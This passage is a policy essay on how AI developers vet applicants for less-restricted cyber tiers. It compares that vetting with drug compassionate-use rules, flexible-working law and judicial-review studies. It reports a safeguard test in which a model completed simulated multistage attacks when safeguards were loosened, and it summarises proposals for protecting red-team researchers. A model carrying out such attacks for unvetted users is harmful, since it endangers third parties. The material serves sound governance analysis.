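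Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks. Specialized Access has no target, because the company reviews those applicants together with the US government. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are currently taking longer because of high demand, and that applicants whose review is late don't need to contact support.

Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, but its value depends on their work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of ten simulated multistage attacks five times. Under Defense Access, safeguards interrupted 46 of the 50 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and 34 succeeded. A team that analyses malware could manage with Defense Access for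 a few weeks, but a firm that simulates attacks could do little of its main work with it.

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which it launched in May 2026. In August it added two tiers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Daybreak Blue covers defensive work and accepts individuals, while Daybreak Red covers more advanced testing and accepts applications only from organisations. OpenAI says that it weighs identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. It gives no thresholds, so a small firm cannot tell whether its contribution would be large enough. OpenAI states more clearly that a contract or purchase alone doesn't guarantee access.

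OpenAI also discloses less about timing and reasons. In its troubleshooting guide, the company says the identity check may be quick but the final timing depends on a broader review, for which it sets no target. If an account remains ineligible, support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI's form for organisations, *Request Daybreak Access*, warns that incomplete or inaccurate answers may cause delay or failure, but an applicant who gets no details cannot tell whether their answers were the problem.

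| Part of the duty | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Tiers and detailed evidence lists; a match does not guarantee approval | Tiers, account-security rules and general factors without thresholds |
| Decision-maker | The company, with the US government for the top tier; no named team | The company; no named team |
| Deadline | Targets of two days and two weeks; none for the top tier | No target |
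| Reasons | An emailed decision, with no promise of reasons | No details of verification checks; some notices of lost access identify the unmet requirement |
| Correcting errors | The company may ask for more information; a new application after seven days | The company may ask for clarification; another attempt only where the system offers one |
| Reconsideration by someone new | None described | None described; support staff cannot override a decision |
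| Statistics on applications | None on the programme page | None on the programme pages |

Both companies have put most of their effort into the stages before a decision and tell applicants much less about what happens after a refusal. Under Anthropic's seven-day rule, an applicant with new evidence loses only a week, but one that has already sent everything on the list has nothing obvious to add.

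A complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, illustrates the problem. The writer, a security researcher at a large company, said that Anthropic had verified him instantly. OpenAI's programme accepted his identity documents but then told him that it couldn't verify his identity or that his account was ineligible. He suspected a software fault, partly because a teammate had been verified after several tries on different devices, but also wondered whether applying first through the route for organisations had caused the problem. OpenAI's representative replied that the company could not explain or manually override the result, and that the programme did not support retries or appeals. After he complained again, the representative said the investigation would continue through his support ticket.

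This is one man's account, and OpenAI may have had a sound reason to refuse him. But he could not tell whether the refusal came from a judgement or a bug, and apparently the support staff couldn't either. OpenAI has acknowledged one such bug, a technical fault in its verification process that led it to remove Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts. It apologised and told those users to apply again, without guaranteeing that they would regain access. If the fault had admitted people who didn't qualify, OpenAI was right to check them again. But a user who had qualified all along still lost a working tool through the company's mistake, and then had to prove eligibility a second time.

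Anthropic's programme also gives existing users limited protection. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. Suspending an account at once makes sense when somebody may be attacking a hospital. There is much less reason to deny the user an explanation or a review afterwards, because the danger has passed by then.

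Both companies have separate programmes for biology. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to researchers through its Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for a narrower group, selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers indicators such as their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI accepts that its standard safeguards can cause considerable friction for researchers doing beneficial work. The service agreement may be a relevant condition if OpenAI uses it to bind laboratories to safety rules, but it may also just be a way to favour customers. A careful laboratory without an agreement would need to know the reason for the requirement, because if the reason is safety, it could offer to sign the safety rules on their own.

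### What researchers proposed in 2024

Researchers had asked for better access procedures two years before these programmes took their present form. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, described developers' access decisions as ad hoc, opaque and poorly supported by evidence. They pointed out that OpenAI's safety framework referred to limiting dangerous models to trusted parties without giving criteria for a trusted party. They also doubted that companies would choose well by default, since looser access might bring in more paying customers even if it helped malicious users.

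Kembery and Reed proposed that each developer adopt a Responsible Access Policy as part of its safety framework. The developer would test what a model can do under each form of access, because a user who can retrain a model may be able to do far more with it than one who can only chat with it. It would also assess the skills, resources and likely aims of different groups of users, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking each form of access. Kembery and Reed suggested summarising the results in a grid of user groups, such as governments, auditors, researchers and the public, against forms of access. Each cell would show whether the evidence suggested that access was safe and beneficial, that it would probably do more harm than good, or that more research was needed.

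Developers have since adopted parts of this, though not necessarily because of the paper. Anthropic and OpenAI both sort users into groups and match the groups to tiers. Anthropic also ran 50 simulated attacks under each set of safeguards, which is the kind of test Kembery and Reed wanted. These tests measure what the safeguards let through, but they provide little evidence of how likely each group is to misuse it.

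Advance commitments are rarer, and most concern losing access. OpenAI says individuals can lose access to Daybreak if they turn off its advanced account security or no longer have an approved hardware key. Anthropic has announced that Defense Access will require stronger sign-in methods from December 15, 2026. Neither company promises to admit everyone who meets stated conditions. Kembery and Reed also wanted developers to report what would change their decisions. This would have helped the water companies that were waiting to join Glasswing in May 2026.

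Safety researchers have a further problem, because their work can look like an attack. To find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for that help, and an automated system may close her account. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research that follows the usual rules for disclosing flaws.

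Somebody then has to decide who counts as a good-faith researcher. Longpre and co-authors worried that developers would favour researchers who were friendly to them, and noted that existing research-access programmes lacked independence from the companies. They proposed that developers let independent bodies, such as universities, approve researchers, and that researchers who lost their accounts have a transparent way to appeal. Developers would still set the safety rules under this proposal.

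Neither the Cyber Verification Program nor Daybreak includes this independent element. Both companies decide for themselves who gets access, and neither describes an appeal to anyone outside the company. This matters more for a researcher who wants to publish evidence that the developer's safeguards fail, because the findings may embarrass the developer. It matters less for a bank's security team, because the developer also wants the bank's software repaired. A university committee handling applications may lack the information to recognise a hostile applicant, so the developer could keep a veto for specific security concerns and explain each veto to the committee in confidence.

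### How reasons can help an attacker

Developers have a serious argument against giving applicants full reasons for a refusal. Suppose criminals set up a fake security firm and apply for a hacking tool. The developer runs ten checks that it doesn't publish, and the firm fails three. If the refusal lists the three failures, the criminals can fix those parts of their story and try again a week later. If it gives no reasons and they change one thing at a time, they may need ten more applications. At one a week, that takes ten weeks and gives the developer ten more chances to notice them. They could change all ten things at once, but that would take more work.

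An honest firm that fails the same three checks by accident suffers the same delay. The benefit of secrecy justifies that delay only for checks that a dishonest applicant could easily get around once it knew about them. For example, the developer might compare an applicant's network address or payment details with those of accounts it has already banned. Criminals who learn this can use a different address or different payment details.

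Other checks work even when everyone knows about them. Cryptographers have a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Anthropic already publishes many of its requirements for testing firms, and it asks for links to sources it can check independently, such as public registries. A criminal who reads the requirements still has to obtain a real credit for finding a vulnerability, or persuade two certified testers to join the firm. Either is possible but slow and expensive, and knowing the requirements doesn't make it much easier.

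A developer can therefore decide whether to disclose a reason by asking what the applicant would do with it. If the applicant can overcome the objection only by becoming a safer user, the developer should disclose the reason. OpenAI does this when it tells someone who has lost access to Daybreak that their security settings no longer qualify. The user responds by fixing the settings, as OpenAI wants. The contractor's case is equally easy because the engineer's post is public. Telling the contractor about it would reveal nothing about how the developer detects criminals, only that the developer reads what applicants' staff publish, which any applicant could guess.

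For the remaining checks, a developer might give partial reasons by naming the general type of problem (identity, permission to test a system, account security or suspected misuse) and saying whether more evidence could help. An honest applicant who reads "identity" can look for a misspelled company name. But a real criminal who reads "suspected misuse" learns that the developer has noticed him, and he may abandon the account before investigators can learn more. If a former employee reported the misuse and was the only other person who knew about it, the reason may also expose that employee.

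If a developer explained every refusal except those based on suspicion, criminals would soon learn that an unexplained refusal meant the developer suspected them. American intelligence agencies face the same problem when people ask for secret files. They sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a file exists, which protects the secret only if they give the same answer when there is no file. A developer would likewise have to leave some refusals unexplained even when it didn't suspect the applicant. OpenAI's blanket silence about its checks avoids this problem, because a fraudster and an honest applicant who made a mistake on the form get the same message.

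The innocent applicants who provide the cover are then the people least able to correct a mistake, because they don't know what the developer believes about them. Somebody who can see the whole file has to look for errors on their behalf. At a minimum, the developer could have a second employee review every refusal it won't explain, without waiting for the applicant to ask. That employee could check, for instance, whether a suspicious payment came from another company with a similar name.

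## Duties to consider without a duty to agree: unapproved medicines and flexible working

American drug companies and British and Australian employers work under rules like those a developer might adopt for access requests. A drug company must publish how it handles requests for medicines that the regulator has not yet approved, but it may refuse all of them. An employer must consider a worker's request for different hours, but how freely it may refuse varies by country and has changed over time.

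### How a patient obtains an unapproved drug

The main way to get an unapproved drug in the United States is to join a clinical trial, according to *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, a report for Congress (Bodie, 2021). Patients who are too ill to qualify for a trial or live too far from one can seek expanded access, also called compassionate use, which the FDA oversees.

A patient who wants an unapproved drug first needs a doctor who thinks that it is worth the risk and that no approved treatment would do as well. The doctor asks the manufacturer for the drug and, if the manufacturer agrees, applies to the FDA, which can refuse if there is too little evidence of benefit or the added risk is unreasonable. An ethics board must also approve the treatment, although *Ethics review in compassionate use* notes that in an emergency the doctor can start at once and notify the board later. Neither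 the FDA nor the board can make an unwilling manufacturer supply the drug, as the FDA acknowledged in an internal policy that the trade publication Pink Sheet mentions in *J&J's Compassionate Use Advisory Cmte. May Become Industry Model*.

The FDA received 1,262 requests for access to unapproved medicines in 2015, nearly 25% more than in 2010, according to Mullard (2016), in *Arthur Caplan*. It approves most of them. But nobody knew how many requests companies had turned down before the FDA saw them, according to Scientific American's *Fairer Way to Distribute Last-Ditch Drugs Gets Real-World Trial*. The public still tended to blame the FDA, according to Brookings' *Four As of expanding access to life saving treatments and regulatory implications*.

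Companies have serious reasons to refuse. The patients are often very ill, and a death during treatment might count against the drug when the FDA decides whether to approve it. Patients who can get the drug directly also have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. Giving them the drug also leaves fewer doses for the trial. If trials fail or slow down, future patients wait longer for the drug.

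### The duty to publish a policy

Congress imposed a modest duty on these companies in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Under the resulting section of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, a company developing a drug for a serious disease must publish its policy on expanded access requests. The policy must give contact details, the procedure for making a request, the general criteria for judging requests, a reference to the record of the relevant trial, and the time the company expects to take to acknowledge a request. The duty starts when the drug enters mid-stage trials, or earlier if the FDA places it in certain expedited programs.

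Congress set no deadline for the decision itself and did not require companies to give reasons or reconsider. Under the Act, publishing a policy does not guarantee any patient a drug, and the company may revise the policy at any time. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a non-profit that works with the FDA, says in its guide *Companies and sponsors* that a company may even publish a policy of refusing everyone. The foundation's directory, *Begin Your Search*, includes Sagimet's policy, which says that the company will try to acknowledge requests within 15 business days (three weeks) and that its decisions are final.

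A published policy still helps, because a doctor who reads that a company grants no requests can try another company the same afternoon. Even a notice like that would have been somewhat useful to the water companies waiting to join Glasswing in May 2026. However, the duty to publish doesn't help a patient who meets all the published criteria and gets a one-line refusal, because *Title 21* gives her no way to find out whether the company applied them at all.

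### Two attempts to win access in court

The Abigail Alliance, a group of terminally ill patients and their supporters, argued that the US Constitution gave such patients a right to drugs that had passed the first phase of testing. That phase usually involves 20 to 80 people and mainly checks whether a drug is safe enough for further trials. In 2006, a majority of a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) sided with the Alliance. The full court reversed that decision by eight votes to two in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. Eschenbach* (2007).

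The Alliance compared a patient taking an experimental drug to someone fighting off an attacker. Judge Griffith replied for the majority that self-defence covers reasonable force against a danger, and that nobody had shown these drugs to be safe or effective. He also found a long American tradition of regulating dangerous medicines, starting with a Virginia law of 1736. Because he found no fundamental right, the government needed only a rational basis for its restrictions, and protecting patients from unsafe drugs was one. He left elected politicians free to strike a different balance. Judge Rogers, dissenting, argued that the majority had confused whether people have a right to try to save their own lives with whether the government has a strong enough reason to limit that right.

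The Alliance was suing the government, so a victory would only have removed the FDA's objection. The law firm Hogan Lovells observed that manufacturers would still have been free to refuse.

The family of Jacob Gunvalson, a boy with a fatal muscle-wasting disease, sued PTC Therapeutics, saying that its officers had promised him the company's experimental drug. In August 2008 a trial judge ordered PTC to give Jacob's doctor the information needed to apply to the FDA. PTC's chief executive, quoted in Relias Media's *Judge's ruling may have ominous repercussions in CT industry*, replied that exceptions for individual patients were dangerous at that stage because patients might stop joining trials and a bad result could delay approval.

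The Third Circuit appeals court cancelled the order that December in *Gunvalson v. PTC Therapeutics Inc* (2008). To enforce the promise, the family had to show that it was clear and definite and that they had reasonably relied on it. A PTC vice-president had told Jacob's mother that missing one trial would not by itself keep him out of all the later ones. The court held that this was not a promise of anything specific. It also found that nothing PTC said had led the family to give up a place in the trial, because the doctor running it had already ruled Jacob ineligible.

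A security contractor that sued over a developer's promise to consider applications carefully would probably fail in the same way. It would struggle to find a clearer promise to rely on, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to admit everyone who meets its criteria.

### The Right to Try Act

In May 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets some patients take unapproved drugs if the manufacturer agrees, without permission from the FDA or an ethics board. Under the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigational drugs for use by eligible patients*, a patient qualifies if she has a life-threatening disease, has run out of approved treatments, cannot join a trial of the drug and gives written consent. The drug must have completed the first phase of testing and still be in active development.

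Manufacturers may still refuse, and the Act protects them from liability for doing so. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had already dismissed similar state laws as "feel-good" measures, because the FDA approved most requests anyway. The same criticism applies to the federal Act, which removed the need for the FDA's permission but not the manufacturer's. Nobody counted how often manufacturers refused. Each year they have to report the doses they supply, the patients treated and any serious side effects, but not the requests they refuse.

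Congress made it easier for manufacturers to agree. The FDA normally cannot use a bad outcome from treatment under the Act to delay a drug's approval, unless it decides the outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety. Manufacturers that follow the Act also cannot be sued over the treatment. These protections address two reasons for refusing, but manufacturers may still refuse because supplies are scarce or because they need patients for clinical trials.

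### The Janssen committee

In 2015 Janssen, the drug-making arm of Johnson & Johnson, expected many requests for daratumumab, a promising new drug for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. It asked outsiders to help choose which patients would get the drug, and Caplan and his colleagues at New York University set up the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee (CompAC). Kearns, Bateman-House and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Novel Approach to Compassionate Use Allocation* that celebrities, politicians and a company's own executives may press for special treatment, and that social media campaigns add to the pressure. The committee kept its members' names secret at first so that nobody could lobby them.

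The committee had eight voting members, plus Caplan and a deputy as non-voting chairs. They came from the United States, Britain, Canada, Poland and Lebanon. Each week, a doctor, an ethicist and a patient advocate from the committee voted. They did not know the patient's name, sex or nationality, or who the requesting doctor was. Every requesting doctor filled in the same form. The committee promised an answer within five business days, or 24 hours in an emergency.

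The committee rejected a lottery, which would have ignored differences in how much patients could benefit, and first come, first served, which would have favoured those with well-informed doctors. Its members asked whether the drug was likely to do more harm than good, whether it had some chance of working, and whether the patient could benefit for a sustained period. If there was not enough of the drug for every patient who met these criteria, they could consider age, sole responsibility for dependants and past participation in a trial. Janssen kept the final decision, as the law required, but promised to explain any departure from the committee's advice.

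Janssen received 331 requests in 19 months, of which doctors withdrew seven. Its medical staff then screened out 144. According to Johnson & Johnson's *The Compassionate Use Advisory Committee*, 62 of these had an unfavourable or unknown balance of benefit and risk, 56 were for patients who could use an approved treatment or join a trial or wider access programme, and 26 failed for other reasons, such as incomplete data. The committee reviewed the remaining 180 and recommended approving 163, or 91%. Janssen accepted all those recommendations and approved requests for two more patients after their doctors sent new medical information.

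The 91% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the committee would have judged Janssen's refusals, because it never saw most of them. Many were probably sound, since a patient who can take an approved drug should usually try it first. But judging that a patient's risks are too high or too uncertain is harder, and Janssen made 62 of those judgements without the committee. Pfizer tried the opposite arrangement in 2014 for researchers who wanted its clinical trial data. As *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* describes, Pfizer could approve a request alone, but an independent panel reviewed requests it had wholly or partly declined, and the panel's decision was binding. Pfizer's arrangement is better for catching wrongful refusals.

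CompAC could also consider only patients whose doctors applied. A small number of doctors had sent most of the requests, and the members wondered whether others had not heard of the programme or had struggled with its English-language form. *An Industry Perspective on Compassionate Use in Europe* reports a similar imbalance on a larger scale. Between January 2020 and April 2023, four large companies approved 2,698 requests from France but only 361 from Germany. The paper suggests that national rules and doctors' awareness explain part of such differences. An AI developer that handles every application fairly may likewise serve mainly the firms that know how to apply.

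Kearns and colleagues judged that the pilot had made sound decisions quickly and fairly, but they were members of the committee, and Janssen paid its administrative costs. The committee had no good way to check whether it had chosen the right patients, because Janssen could give it only the number of repeat orders, not data on how the patients fared. It also did not have to ration for long, because supplies improved within months. Still, Janssen found the arrangement useful enough to have four such committees by 2018. MacCracken, Kearns and Caplan marked the collaboration's tenth anniversary in 2025 in *A Pioneering Industry-Academia Collaboration Celebrates 10 Years*.

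Bioethics Today's *Cost of Compassionate Use is Simply Too High* objected to the whole practice, arguing that desperate patients hear "compassionate use" and think of a cure that someone is keeping from them. Daratumumab turned out to work, and the FDA approved it in November 2015. A committee that followed the same fair procedure but gave out a drug that later failed would have had much less to celebrate.

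### Flexible working in the United Kingdom

British parents of young children gained a right to request flexible working in 2003. Parliament extended it to most other employees in 2014, and since April 2024 employees have been able to ask from their first day in a job. Farrer & Co's *Flexible working under the Employment Rights Bill* sets out the current duties. An employer must answer within two months, consult the employee before refusing, and base any refusal on at least one of eight business reasons. These include extra cost, difficulty meeting customer demand, harm to quality or performance, and being unable to reorganise the work.

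The eight reasons restrict employers less than they seem to, because the employer only has to believe that one of them applies. An employment tribunal can check whether the employer followed the procedure and whether it relied on incorrect facts. In Commotion Ltd v Rutty (2006), a warehouse worker asked for a three-day week to look after her granddaughter. Her employer refused, saying this would harm performance. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a tribunal could examine the evidence for that claim, and upheld a ruling that there was none. But it said a tribunal could not ask whether the employer had acted fairly or reasonably.

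Suppose a receptionist asks to start at ten instead of nine, and the employer refuses because nobody would be at the desk for an hour. If a colleague already covers the desk from eight, the employer has its facts wrong and the receptionist can win. If the desk really would be empty, the tribunal cannot reject the employer's reason just because only three visitors a month arrive before ten.

The Employment Rights Act 2025, which became law on December 18, 2025 according to CMS's *Employment Rights Act tracker* (2026), will let the tribunal go further. Crossland Solicitors' *Flexible working* explains that an employer will be able to refuse a request only if it considers that one of the eight reasons applies and if the refusal is reasonable. The receptionist could then argue that three visitors a month do not justify refusing her. In the UK government's *Factsheet flexible working* (2026),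 ministers said they wanted employers to accept reasonable requests more often, and that flexible working particularly helps parents, carers and people with health conditions. They also wanted the new consultation process to prompt both sides to look for workable alternatives.

This test is not yet in force. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* reports that it is expected in autumn 2027 and that the government decided against giving employees a statutory right to appeal within the company. The remedies will stay weak. According to Osborne Clarke's *Flexible working health wellbeing*, a tribunal can award up to eight weeks' pay, capped at £751 a week, or order the employer to reconsider. An employer that loses will therefore pay at most £6,008 under this law, and may refuse again with a better explanation. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *Employment Rights Act* thought the new test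 might have limited impact. They may be right about large employers, which can afford the award and the legal advice, but a small firm might well agree to a ten o'clock start to avoid a hearing.

### Flexible working in Australia

From 2009, Australian law allowed employers to refuse certain requests for flexible working only on reasonable business grounds, a stricter limit than Britain's. But for fourteen years, most workers had nowhere to challenge an unreasonable refusal. The national employment tribunal, now called the Fair Work Commission, could hear a dispute about a refusal's grounds only if a contract or workplace agreement allowed it, and employers faced no civil penalty for refusing on unreasonable grounds.

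Amendments that took effect on June 6, 2023, gave the Commission power to settle these disputes. The Commission said the amendments were meant to make employers consider requests more rigorously and to give workers a way to resolve disputes over refusals. Another aim of the wider Act is to help employees balance work and family. The right to request flexible working covers groups such as parents of school-age children, carers, disabled people and workers aged 55 or over, usually after a year in the job.

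An employer must now reply in writing within 21 days. Before refusing, it must discuss the request with the worker, genuinely try to reach an agreement and consider how a refusal would affect them. If it still refuses, it must explain which business grounds apply and say what other changes it would accept. The Commission normally tries conciliation first if a dispute reaches it. If that fails, it can order the employer to grant the request or make a different change.

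The leading case is the Fair Work Commission's *Paper Australia Pty Ltd trading as Opal Australian Paper v Anthony May* (2025). Since 2011, May had finished work at 3:30 on Thursdays to collect his children from school. In 2024 the company ended the arrangement after an audit found that individual rosters might breach its collective agreement. It did not claim that May's hours had caused any practical problem. An employers' association argued that the law gave him only a right to request flexible hours. Three senior members of the Commission disagreed, because the law also limited the grounds on which the company could refuse, and a collective agreement could not remove that protection. They upheld an order that the company grant his request.

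Workers won two other early cases. In 2024 the Fair Work Commission found that FedEx had not established reasonable grounds for refusing Peter Ridings's request to work remotely, and issued an order. In January 2025 Karlene Chandler asked the bank Westpac to let her work from home so that she could take her six-year-old twins to and from school. HRD's *Westpac worker wins right to work from home* reports that the bank refused two months later, and also rejected her offer to work two days a week at a nearby branch. Westpac defended its general hybrid work policy and predicted a loss of productivity. According to Codea's *Case summary Karlene Chandler v Westpac Banking Corporation 2025 FWC 3115*, the Commission found that the bank had neither engaged with her properly nor shown reasonable grounds for refusing, and ordered it to grant the request.

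Employers have also won cases. The Fair Work Commission dismissed the claims in *Shane Gration v Bendigo Bank* (2024) and *Deborah Lloyd v Australia And New Zealand Banking Group Limited* (2024). It dismissed Lloyd's because she had not made a valid request and the bank's grounds were reasonable in any case. These five cases don't show how often employers refuse requests or how often they are wrong to, because neither country requires employers to report refusals and most workers who are refused never bring a case.

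### Why the weaker claim gets the stronger review

| Regime | Reasons a company may give for refusing | What an outsider can do about a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| US expanded access | Any lawful reason | Nothing, if the company has published its policy |
| US Right to Try | Any lawful reason | Nothing; the Act rules out liability |
| UK flexible working now | Eight business reasons, if the employer considers that one applies | Check procedure and facts; award limited pay or order reconsideration |
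| UK flexible working, expected autumn 2027 | The same reasons, if the refusal is also reasonable | Check reasonableness as well; the same remedies |
| Australian flexible working since June 2023 | Reasonable business grounds | Order the employer to grant the request or make another change |

A dying patient who wants an unapproved drug has far more at stake than a father who wants to leave work early on Thursdays, but the father has much stronger legal protection. How closely the law reviews a refusal therefore doesn't depend reliably on how badly the applicant needs something. One explanation is that a mistaken order could do more harm in a drug case. If the Commission wrongly gives a worker a new roster, the employer loses some productivity and can raise the matter again. A tribunal that wrongly ordered a company to supply a drug could hasten a patient's death or disrupt a trial that thousands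 of others depend on. The Commission also needs only ordinary evidence about staffing and customers, whereas a drug tribunal would have to predict the effects of a substance that scientists are still testing.

Both explanations count against strong outside review of access to the most dangerous AI models, but much less against review of refusals that have little to do with danger. If a developer turns down the contractor, saying its own staff are too busy to vet another small firm, a reviewer can examine that claim much as the Commission examined Westpac's.

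### How far the comparison holds for AI models

A patient who takes an experimental drug mostly risks her own health and can consent to that risk, whereas a misused hacking model would harm people who haven't consented. A developer can therefore have a reason to refuse access that a drug company rarely has. But potential harm to strangers is also a reason to grant access, because wrongly refusing the contractor leaves the utility's customers exposed, while wrongly refusing a patient a drug mainly harms her and her family.

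Drug companies and employers also know much more than AI developers do about who is asking. A licensed doctor vouches for the patient, and few people would fake advanced myeloma to get a drug. May's employer had known him for almost forty years. A developer may know an applicant only through documents and a website, and criminals have a strong motive to forge both. CompAC could approve nine in ten of the requests it saw partly because almost nobody who applied meant any harm, so a developer should not treat that rate as a target.

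Under expanded access, the FDA also checks a manufacturer's decision to supply a drug, so it can catch the mistake if the company agrees too readily. AI developers mostly have to catch their own mistakes, except where a government helps to vet applicants for the most permissive tiers. This makes it riskier to push developers towards agreeing. Congress encouraged drug companies to agree by shielding them from lawsuits, and a similar shield might persuade a nervous developer to admit more small firms. But it would also make the developer less careful about harm to third parties, who would then have nobody to sue.

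A developer can log how approved users work with a hosted model, whereas Janssen's committee could not find out how its patients fared. After a year, the developer could compare the firms it nearly refused with those it admitted easily, and relax any check that had not predicted misuse.

Those logs also make some AI cases similar to May's. Thirteen years of early Thursdays made it hard for his employer to argue that the arrangement harmed the business. If a developer withdraws or refuses to renew a contractor's access to a restricted model, a year of use without incident gives the contractor similar evidence. A first-time applicant has no such record. The contractor's record would not settle the matter, because a new model may be more dangerous and an attacker may behave well for a year before striking. The Commission also accepted that rules against fatigue in pilots and truck drivers would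 probably be a very persuasive reason to refuse different hours. A developer could similarly rely on a law that barred it from serving the contractor. If it cited only its own policy, it would still have to explain why that policy justified refusing this particular firm.

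## What happens to refusals after review

When a British tribunal orders an employer to reconsider a flexible-working request, the employer can refuse again with a better explanation. Lawyers and governments have often assumed that public bodies also tend to repeat their refusals after losing in court. If they are right, process review gives most refused applicants only a fuller explanation of the same decision. Researchers in the United States, Australia and Britain have tested this assumption by finding out what happened to people who had won their cases.

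### Decisions that courts sent back

After losing in court, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has sometimes kept its decision with a better explanation and sometimes changed it. In Michigan v. EPA (2015), the Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered costs before it decided to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants. *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand* (Glicksman and Hammond, 2017) describes how the EPA reissued the same rule early the next year with a better explanation, using cost data that it largely had already. After Massachusetts v. EPA, the agency eventually changed its decision. In 2008, under President Bush, it published reasons for not regulating greenhouse gases from new cars. In 2009, under President Obama, it found that the gases endangered public health. The election probably contributed as much to this change as the Court's ruling did.

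Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, asked how often a court's ruling controls what the agency does next in the same case. They collected federal appeals court decisions from 1965 to 1985 that directly reviewed agency actions, and followed up cases that the courts had sent back to the agency. Challengers obtained major changes in their favour in about 40% of the cases followed up. In a similar Australian study, *Judicial review outcomes*, Creyke and McMillan (2004) found that the applicant eventually got a favourable outcome in about 60% of the cases in which the Federal Court had set a decision aside. A favourable outcome is easier to achieve than a major change, so the higher figure doesn't show that Australian agencies are more obliging than American ones.

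The figure for England and Wales is higher still. *The Value and Effects of Judicial Review* (Bondy, Platt and Sunkin, 2015) covers all 502 judicial review cases that reached a final hearing in the 20 months from July 2010. Claimants won at least part of their case in 221 of them (44%). The claimants' solicitors answered questionnaires about 198 of the cases. Once appeals were over, claimants had won 100 of these 198 cases, and in 43 of those wins a court had invalidated a public body's decision. The public body had since decided again in 34 cases, favouring the claimant in 30 and repeating its original decision in four.

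That is a success rate of 88%. It would have been 70% even if all nine outstanding decisions had gone against the claimants. In the fresh decisions, for example, a prisoner was released after a new parole review, a disabled person received a larger care budget and a language school kept its licence. But the numbers are small, and they come from the claimants' lawyers, who may remember their successes better. Bondy and colleagues could not check them properly against the other side's account because fewer than a quarter of the public bodies' solicitors replied.

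In *Remand and Dialogue in Administrative Law* (2019), Walker and Saywell avoided this problem by using the agency's own records. They asked the US government for its new decisions in immigration cases that appeals courts had sent back, and matched 213 of these decisions to the court rulings. The immigrant won at least some of the relief originally sought in 108 cases (50.7%) and lost in 44 (20.7%). The other 61 are hard to classify. In 34, the authorities closed or ended the proceedings, sometimes because the immigrant had qualified to stay in another way, and in at least four cases because the immigrant had died. Another 20 were still undecided.

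The Board of Immigration Appeals, the agency's own appeal body, discussed the court's reasons in 79% of its new decisions. In one decision, it admitted that it had the date of a criminal conviction wrong and corrected it. In another, it carefully considered the court's criticism and "respectfully" reaffirmed its earlier decision.

These studies show that it is not rare for public bodies to change their decisions after review. They are weaker evidence about review limited to procedure, because the courts could also correct misreadings of the law and unreasonable conclusions. An agency that misread a statute may have no lawful way to refuse again, but one that failed to give reasons can supply them and refuse again. Winning on procedure alone therefore probably changes the outcome less often than these figures suggest.

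The court also did not always cause the change. Bondy and colleagues accept that some public bodies had new information by the time they decided again, were responding to changed circumstances, or gave in to avoid the cost of another case. To measure the effect of review itself, a researcher would need a comparison group of similar, unreviewed refusals, and none of the four studies has one.

### Disputes that never reach a judgment

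Fewer than 3% of the judicial review claims lodged in England and Wales in 2013 reached a final hearing, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The true statistics behind judicial review’s success rates* (2015). Judges refused permission to proceed for many of the rest, and claimants withdrew others, often because the public body had conceded. An earlier study for the Public Law Project, a legal charity, followed nearly 1,500 claims. In those that settled before a judge had considered permission, 46% of claimants obtained a particular benefit they had sought.

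A count of final judgments leaves out all these concessions. In earlier research, housing and homelessness cases made up about a quarter of the claims lodged, but they were only 2% of the judgments that Bondy and colleagues studied, mainly because so many settle. A public body will usually concede its least defensible refusals first, so those that reach judgment are the ones it most wants to keep. The prospect of review may therefore change more decisions than the rulings do.

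The sample is also skewed in the other direction, because only determined and well-advised people get as far as a ruling. Over 92% of the immigrants whom Walker and Saywell studied had a lawyer after the court sent their case back, compared with fewer than 40% of people facing removal from the United States generally. Federal appeals courts review less than 2% of the agency's immigration decisions. Someone without a lawyer who received an equally bad decision would probably not be in the sample.

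For similar reasons, an agency's win rate is weak evidence of how strictly courts review its decisions. If judges become more deferential, people with middling cases may stop suing, and the win rate can stay the same even though the agency has more freedom. *Deference Realities* (2026) compares periods in which American courts used different rules of deference and finds no consistent link between the rule and how often agencies won.

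A legal challenge can help even when it fails. In the English study, solicitors reported some tangible benefit for 41 of the 103 claimants whose cases the court had dismissed, compared with 75 of the 95 who had won at least in part. One council successfully defended its cuts to care services but then dropped some of the cuts, rewrote its form for assessing the effects on disabled people and trained its staff. It told the researchers that the challenge had been unjustified but that it now had better tools.

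Some successful challenges come too late to help. Rock and Weeks, in *Getting What You Want From Administrative Law*, give the example of an owner who proves that the government unlawfully cancelled her business licence, but only after the business has closed. In the American immigration cases, half of the new decisions came more than 1.6 years after the court's ruling. The quickest took 99 days and the slowest 9.2 years.

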